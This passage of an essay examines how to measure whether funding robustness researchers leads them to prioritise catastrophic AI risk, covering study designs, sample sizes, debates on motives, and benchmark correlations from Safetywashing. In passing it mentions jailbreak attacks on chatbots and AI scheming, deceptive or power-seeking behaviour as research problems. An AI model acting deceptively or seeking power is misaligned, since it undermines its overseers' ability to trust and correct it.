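In Silva and Oduro's data, safety grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Almost any group of robustness researchers followed through those years would probably seem to have moved toward safety, whether or not anyone had funded them. Historians of science have a similar problem, and *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (2026) deals with it by comparing fifty scientists who worked on gravitation with the rest of their field in the same period.

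For grants, the usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among unfunded researchers from the change among funded ones. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the outcome is the share of researchers who publicly give catastrophic risk as the main reason for their work.

| Group | Before the grants | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 funded researchers | 10 (5%) | 50 (25%) | +20 points |
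| 200 unfunded researchers | 8 (4%) | 32 (16%) | +12 points |
| Estimated effect of funding | | | 8 points |

A funder that looked only at its own grantees would count 40 conversions. If, without the grants, they would have changed at the same rate as the unfunded group, 24 of those conversions would have happened anyway and the grants caused 16. Even with 400 people, the estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from about 1 to 15 points, assuming nobody in either group stopped giving catastrophic risk as their main reason.

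The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the grants, both groups would have risen by the same number of points. Funders could easily violate this assumption by choosing people who were already becoming curious about AI risk. If the funded group would have risen by 18 points anyway, the true effect is 2 points, or four people. Several years of earlier records would help test the assumption, which is probably wrong if the groups were diverging before the grants. Similar earlier trends would support the assumption but not prove it.

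The estimate also depends on whether concern is assumed to grow by the same number of points in both groups or by the same factor. The unfunded group's share quadrupled, from 4 to 16 per cent. If the funded group's share would also have quadrupled without grants, it would have reached 20 per cent, and the effect of the grants is 5 points instead of 8. Matching funded researchers with unfunded ones who start from the same level of concern avoids this problem.

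Contact between the groups would bias the estimate in the other direction. A funded professor might persuade an unfunded colleague to prioritize catastrophic risk, which would raise the comparison group's share and make the grant look less effective than it was.

### About two hundred people in each group

Suppose that 10 per cent of similar researchers come to prioritize catastrophic risk without a programme, and that 20 per cent do so with it. A study with two equal groups would need this many people in each:

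(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The study therefore needs about 200 traceable people per group. If only 46 per cent answered, as in the 2024 MATS survey, the organisers would have to start with about 430 per group.

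Even with an unlimited comparison group, the study would need about 85 people from the programme. Open Philanthropy's 11 robustness grantees and 41 fellows would be too few, and so would the 63 graduates of ML Safety Scholars. The roughly 100 people in the two online cohorts of Introduction to ML Safety would be just about enough. BlueDot's 2022 course and Arkose's calls each reached more than 300 people, but neither had a comparison group.

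Smaller effects are much harder to detect. To distinguish a 1 per cent conversion rate from a 2 per cent rate, a study would need about 2,300 people per group. The Center for AI Safety, which recommended control groups, assumed a net shift of about this size for its trojan contest. A conventional study of one contest could not have confirmed that assumption.

### What the public record can supply

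Researchers have started to collect some of the necessary data. *Paper Copilot* (2025) links machine learning authors to the review outcomes of their submissions, and suggests combining this data with other records to study careers. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) covers topic changes among 3.7 million computer scientists and examines which of them move into AI. No one appears to have published a study that follows individual robustness researchers to see whether they take up catastrophic risk.

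Large databases also credit some papers to the wrong people. In a manual check of 100 authors for the study of computer scientists, the matching was 96 per cent accurate, which is very good for a dataset of millions. In a study of 400 people, the same error rate would give about 16 of them the wrong publication history, and some would seem to have changed topic dramatically. The grants in the worked example caused only 16 conversions, so somebody would need to check each person's record by hand.

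Many researchers also have too short a record for a before-and-after comparison. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers, only 4,564 had written more than one. A follow-up would need to include everything a person had published, on any subject, along with talks, blog posts and signed statements.

### A study that somebody could run

Before making any decisions, a fellowship or grant programme could ask every applicant to explain in their own words why they do their research. The selectors would not see these answers, so applicants would have less reason to tailor them. The programme would accept its strongest candidates as usual, then draw lots for the remaining places among applicants the selectors could hardly tell apart. Researchers could then attribute later differences between those who won a place in the draw and those who did not to the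 programme much more confidently.

Funders that refuse to use a lottery could compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. Myers did something similar with health grants, using each application's distance from being funded to help isolate the effect of winning, and followed the applicants' publications for five years. With either method, the result would apply only to borderline applicants, who might benefit more or less than the strongest ones.

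The main difficulty is finding 400 borderline applicants. MATS has plenty of applicants, but most presumably care about safety already. Programmes with a more safety-adjacent framing are smaller, so several would have to pool their applicants or one would have to repeat the lottery over several years.

A lottery for places shows whether the programme works, but not whether a safety-adjacent framing works better than a candid one. To test that, organisers would have to vary the invitation while keeping both versions truthful. They could list robustness researchers who have never written about catastrophic risk, randomly choose half to receive the safety-adjacent invitation, send the rest the candid one, and offer everyone the same programme.

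The analysis must count everyone invited, including those who ignored the email. Suppose organisers send 2,000 invitations of each kind, and 6 per cent of researchers accept the safety-adjacent invitation (120 people) while 3 per cent accept the candid one (60 people). Five years later, 12 participants from each group say that catastrophic risk is the main reason for their work. The two framings were equally effective, since each produced 12 such people from 2,000 invitations. Comparing only participants would make the candid framing look twice as effective (20 per cent against 10), because it put off more of the people who would never have been persuaded.

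With rates this low, reliably distinguishing 0.6 per cent of invited researchers from 1.2 per cent would take about 3,900 invitations of each kind. There are enough researchers, since the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's data accepted more than 20,000 papers in 2025 alone. Colleagues who received different invitations might compare them, so randomising whole research groups would be safer, but it would require an even larger sample.

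Follow-ups at one, three and five years would each measure something different. After one year, people can report new projects and changes of belief while they still remember the programme well. By three years, many doctoral students will have graduated and chosen a job. By five years, most grants will have ended, so a follow-up would show whether people kept working on the subject without the money. Repeated follow-ups also reduce the risk of being misled by where someone works on a single date, a risk illustrated by Madry's moves in and out of OpenAI.

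Blind raters would code everyone's public record at each stage, and surveys would measure the beliefs and motives of those who reply. Rejected applicants have less reason to reply, so the organisers should pay both accepted and rejected applicants. Offering 400 people $100 for each of three surveys would cost at most $120,000, a little over half the average cost of one Open Phil AI Fellow. The organisers should also report the non-response bound separately for each group, because a gap in response rates could look like an effect of the programme.

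### Privacy and publication

Rejected applicants gave their details to get funding and may not want anybody to study their careers. Organisers should therefore ask for consent on the application form, before applicants know the outcome. For past cohorts, the funder would have to contact people itself or find a lawful way to share their names with outside researchers. Results from small groups could also identify people. If a report revealed that one of three grantees at a university had dismissed extinction risk, their colleagues could probably work out who it was.

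Grantees who hope for another grant also have a reason to tell the funder what it wants to hear. An independent university team could collect the answers, keep them from the funder and publish only totals. Informed consent is harder in the invitation experiment, because a form that says the study is about catastrophic risk would undermine the safety-adjacent framing. The team might describe the experiment as a study of research careers and explain its full purpose afterwards, if an ethics board agreed.

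A programme's staff may be tempted not to publish disappointing results. The team could reduce this risk by posting its definitions, its planned analysis and a publication date before the first follow-up, and by keeping the right to publish whatever it finds. The funder should also pay for all five years at the start, because a programme may close, as Arkose did, before it can do its own follow-up.

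If the study began with applicants in 2027, its five-year results would arrive in 2032, when AI and the field might be very different. A quicker version could trace the students whom the Open Phil AI Fellowship rejected for its first four classes, since five years have already passed since the last of those decisions. This would require the funder to still have their applications. There were too few fellows to estimate the award's effect precisely, but the rejected students could provide the base rate that every other estimate lacks.

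## Does it matter if the researcher never adopts the concern?

An image classifier's robustness doesn't depend on whether the person who built it worries about extinction. Some people in AI safety therefore think field-builders should care less about converting researchers and more about the quality of the research. Others think a researcher's reasons matter a great deal, because they affect what she does once her topic stops being useful. Some critics reject the question, because they don't accept catastrophic risk as the measure of success.

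### Judging the work by its content

A commenter on an alignment forum argued that the community should evaluate research by its technical content instead of the motives behind it, partly so that research funding could grow. The comment followed a summary of the field's research that left out many university groups, including Madry's and Liang's. The commenter wrote that a lot of research is relevant to existential risk without being motivated by it, and that some of this research is more relevant than work that is motivated by the risk.

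There is also a practical argument for this, since a paper's results are much easier to check than the motives behind it. Another participant had spent about two hours on academics' papers and websites, and found the work fairly quick to summarise but the motives hard to work out. A paper may exist partly because the problem was interesting, partly because it suited a particular student, and partly because somebody in the group had thoughts about safety.

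Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, tried to estimate how much such work adds up to in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He compared academics in adjacent areas with the dedicated safety community, which was tiny. One roundup he used covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. By his rough estimate, 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, so even a very small relevant share would be a lot of people. He calculated that share as follows:

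relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- *C* is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- *S* is the share that goes into short-term safety.
- *CS* is the share of capabilities work that is also short-term safety work. Making a system less sensitive to noise, for example, is both.
- *SL* is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

Leech then applied an 80 per cent discount, so that an hour of adjacent work counted for a fifth of an hour of work aimed directly at advanced AI. With invented inputs of 80 per cent for C, 2 per cent for S, 5 per cent for CS and 10 per cent for SL, the relevant share is 0.6 per cent. Out of 90,000 academics, that is 540 people, who count as 108 after the discount, about as many as the dedicated researchers in the roundup. If SL is 1 per cent instead, the discounted total is 11.

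Leech concluded that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated community's. He was confident that it was notable, but had little confidence in the particular numbers. The result is proportional to SL, which nobody has a good way to measure. He thought SL was above zero because many long-term problems have present-day versions. For this he relied on the research areas listed in Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which also notes that many principles of existential safety have present-day analogues. His example was Stanford's Center for AI Safety (a different organisation from the nonprofit that ran the ML safety courses), which worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning alignment or human-level AI.

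A commenter named Buck thought there was a roughly 30 per cent chance that Leech was about right, but he expected the discount to be larger, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people trying to do something else would not help much with its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated community did about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. In the invented example, the 540 academics would then count as about 47 dedicated researchers, a discount of 91 per cent instead of 80. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, and Buck named two from the dedicated community in a single year that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just ones he had happened across.

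Another commenter questioned inferring much from the headcount, arguing that a huge number of academics study animals, and some of their work is relevant to animal welfare, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected. Leech said that the question of how often scientists solve a problem by accident deserved its own post.

Leech also predicted that academia would do more safety work over time. Silva and Oduro's conference data support this prediction, but few of the papers were about scheming or controlling AI systems, so the growth does not show that academics are solving the problems Buck had in mind.

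Useful results also have to reach the people who need them. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Only five covered known problems that safety testers tend to overlook, such as model failures on data unlike their training data. Robustness researchers have studied that problem for years, but Yu and colleagues found that such work rarely carries over into safety evaluation. So even if Lena doesn't need to worry about catastrophe, someone who does worry about it may have to read her papers and apply them.

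A blind comparison would be a good test of whether motives matter. Alignment researchers could rate how useful papers' methods and results are for preventing catastrophe, without seeing the authors' names or the introductions. If papers by people who never mention catastrophe scored about as well as papers by people who do, that would support judging work by its content. It would also help to know how many of the techniques that AI companies' safety teams rely on came from researchers with other goals.

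### When a topic stops being useful

Suppose Lena's topic is useful against catastrophe today but won't be in five years, because better models will have solved the problem on their own. She will then have a good reason to leave the topic if she chose it to prevent a catastrophe, but good reasons to stay if she chose it because she enjoys it and is good at it. The blind comparison would miss this difference because it covers only papers she has already written.

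In response to Gates and Burns's pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, one reader worried that gentler introductions, though perhaps more persuasive, might lead people to work on topics less relevant to existential safety. The reader hoped for materials that would persuade machine learning researchers while stating the most pressing concerns directly. On another copy of the study, a commenter said that an important point of disagreement was how much researchers need to think in terms of existential risk to make useful progress on alignment.

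There is some evidence on which safety problems ease as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking on each safety test with their ranking on capability. A correlation near 1 means more capable models nearly always look safer, one near 0 means capability makes little difference, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For image tests, they used separate sets of vision models and measured capability by ordinary accuracy.

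| What the safety tests measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Naturally occurring images that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| Questions used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Older tests of robustness to tricky or altered text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Social bias | −0.37 to 0.33 |
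| Resistance to attacks that make chatbots misbehave | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Resistance to small, calculated changes to images | −0.42 |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for building weapons | −0.88 to −0.81 |

*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, score better on those benchmarks and present the higher scores as safety progress, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

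Some robustness problems mostly go away as models improve, while others persist. A researcher who spent years on naturally difficult images was working on something that better models would mostly have fixed anyway. Ren and colleagues thought that such tests may have measured something distinct in earlier models, so the topic may have lost its relevance while people were working on it. But more capable models remained vulnerable to small changes to images, which critics of robustness research had called too narrow, and to the gibberish strings from the 2023 chatbot paper that Kolter co-wrote. Kolter and Madry had both worked on problems that persisted, and nothing in the correlations suggests that a researcher has to fear extinction to choose one.

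Researchers motivated by catastrophic risk didn't reliably choose lasting problems either. Ren and colleagues noted that research on supervising superhuman AI was popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and attracted little interest elsewhere, yet its tests were among the most closely tied to capability. This is a little unfair to the research, which uses those tests as a source of hard questions for experiments on whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model, rather than to measure the model's own score. Still, Ren and colleagues described a habit of treating work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher had released it, which is a good reason to judge work by its content.

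The paper has limits as a test of adjacent topics. It does not cover anomaly detection or trojans, which had no well-established benchmarks. A low correlation also doesn't make a topic relevant to catastrophe, as the results for social bias show. Several of the researchers, including Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had promoted adversarial robustness for years. But they were willing to criticise their own side's work, since Hendrycks had led the development of the ethics test that scored 0.82.

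In a later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They also found that scores on several kinds of safety test, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more closely with scores on capability tests than with scores on other tests with the same label. Tests of refusing harmful requests and of wrongly refusing harmless ones did measure something separate, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. However, tests that used a language model as the judge resembled one another more than tests of the same concept did. Differences in scoring could therefore explain some of the gap in the table between the older text tests and the chatbot attacks, but not the gap between the two kinds of image test.

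Wang, Han and colleagues studied newer models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). Among 21 of them, the correlation between capability and resistance to attacks on chatbots was 0.08. Among 41, it was 0.34 (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.60). Resistance to these attacks may be starting to improve with capability, but the change between the two sets of models could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples, because a strong trade-off between two safety tests among seven models (−0.64) disappeared when they had 18. Studies of AI agents disagree as well. Stronger models generally behaved more safely in *LPS-Bench* (2026), but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks on which they were more vulnerable or misbehaved more.

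It is therefore hard to predict which adjacent topics will still matter in five years. This makes a researcher's willingness to move more valuable, which is the best argument for caring about her motives. Somebody could test this argument by looking at researchers who worked on a problem that better models later solved, and comparing those who had publicly cited catastrophic risk with those who hadn't. Motives made a difference if the first group moved sooner to problems that remained unsolved, but they mattered less than what was popular in the field if both groups just followed it to chatbots. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

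### Is catastrophic risk the right yardstick?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety should include people who don't share the concern about extinction. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, from searches that ended in November 2023, and sorted the risks into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted images or wrong labels. Others dealt with problems such as poor monitoring, badly specified goals and adversarial attacks. Only a very small fraction explicitly discussed extinction. On this view, a professor who spends her whole career on robustness is doing AI safety research even if she never becomes concerned about extinction.

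Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see three possible drawbacks in tying AI safety to existential risk. It may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to think the field is only about extreme scenarios, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions. The interviews and conversations described earlier give some support to the first, since many researchers disliked openings about existential risk. They still consider existential risk important, but they object to using it to define the field.

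Their count of papers isn't enough to support the whole argument. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find plenty of robustness papers. They acknowledge that they also left out online forums and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. And even a perfect count of what researchers work on wouldn't settle what they should work on.

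In Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh answered the objection that present-day fixes won't work on superintelligent AI. She pointed out that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. That is a good reason to expect present-day safety work to help with many serious accidents, but it is much less reassuring about extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the first failure.

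Other scholars have criticised the influence of money and movements on the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that the focus on existential risk is closely connected with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority), whose institutions have faced substantial criticism. Ahmed and colleagues, whom they cite, argue that forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions sustain a community in which moral convictions and claims to knowledge reinforce each other. The 2022 workshop that gave awards to papers with an appendix on existential risk is an example of what worries these critics, because a donor was rewarding researchers for writing about the donor's concern. Ren and colleagues, who work within the field, similarly complain that researchers may present capabilities work as safety to appeal to grantmakers, and Hobbhahn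 had earlier noticed milder relabelling among academics.

The evidence that money influences what researchers work on and how they describe it is stronger than the evidence that it changes what they believe. The robustness grants, for instance, left few public signs of changed beliefs. Philanthropy also pays for work by people on several sides of this argument, and Schmidt Sciences was the main funder of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review.

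People disagree about how to weigh a small chance of extinction against harms that are already happening, so no observation could fully settle whether catastrophic risk should be the standard. But parts of the disagreement are testable. If companies that were good at preventing everyday failures also turned out to be better at catching deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, the broad approach would look much stronger, even to people who care mainly about extinction. If the two abilities were largely unrelated, a field made up mostly of robustness researchers could do excellent work and still leave the worst risks to a handful of people.

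### Two conversions in a hundred

Suppose a funder pays 100 researchers to work on robustness, and two of them later switch to working directly on catastrophic risk. Assume that all 100 are equally productive, that the robustness work is somewhat relevant to catastrophic risk, and that none of it would have happened without the grants.

With Leech's 80 per cent discount, the 98 who stayed are worth about 20 dedicated researchers, and the two who moved add 2. Conversions then make up only 9 per cent of the benefit, so a low conversion rate matters little. With the 91 per cent discount that Buck's guess implied in the earlier example, the 98 are worth about 9, and conversions make up nearly a fifth of the benefit. If better models solve the robustness problem anyway, the 98 are worth close to nothing against catastrophe, and almost all of the benefit comes from the two conversions. The Center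 for AI Safety's relevance scale could give different answers, because some topics count for a hundred times as much as robustness on it.

These sums would mean little to someone who shares Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's view. The sums leave out the value of a car that reads road signs correctly, and they count the useful safety research of 98 people as a discounted version of something else. On Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's view, a 2 per cent conversion rate is not a failure. Critics of philanthropic influence might be more troubled by a rate of 50 per cent, since they would want to know whether the arguments or the money had persuaded the researchers.
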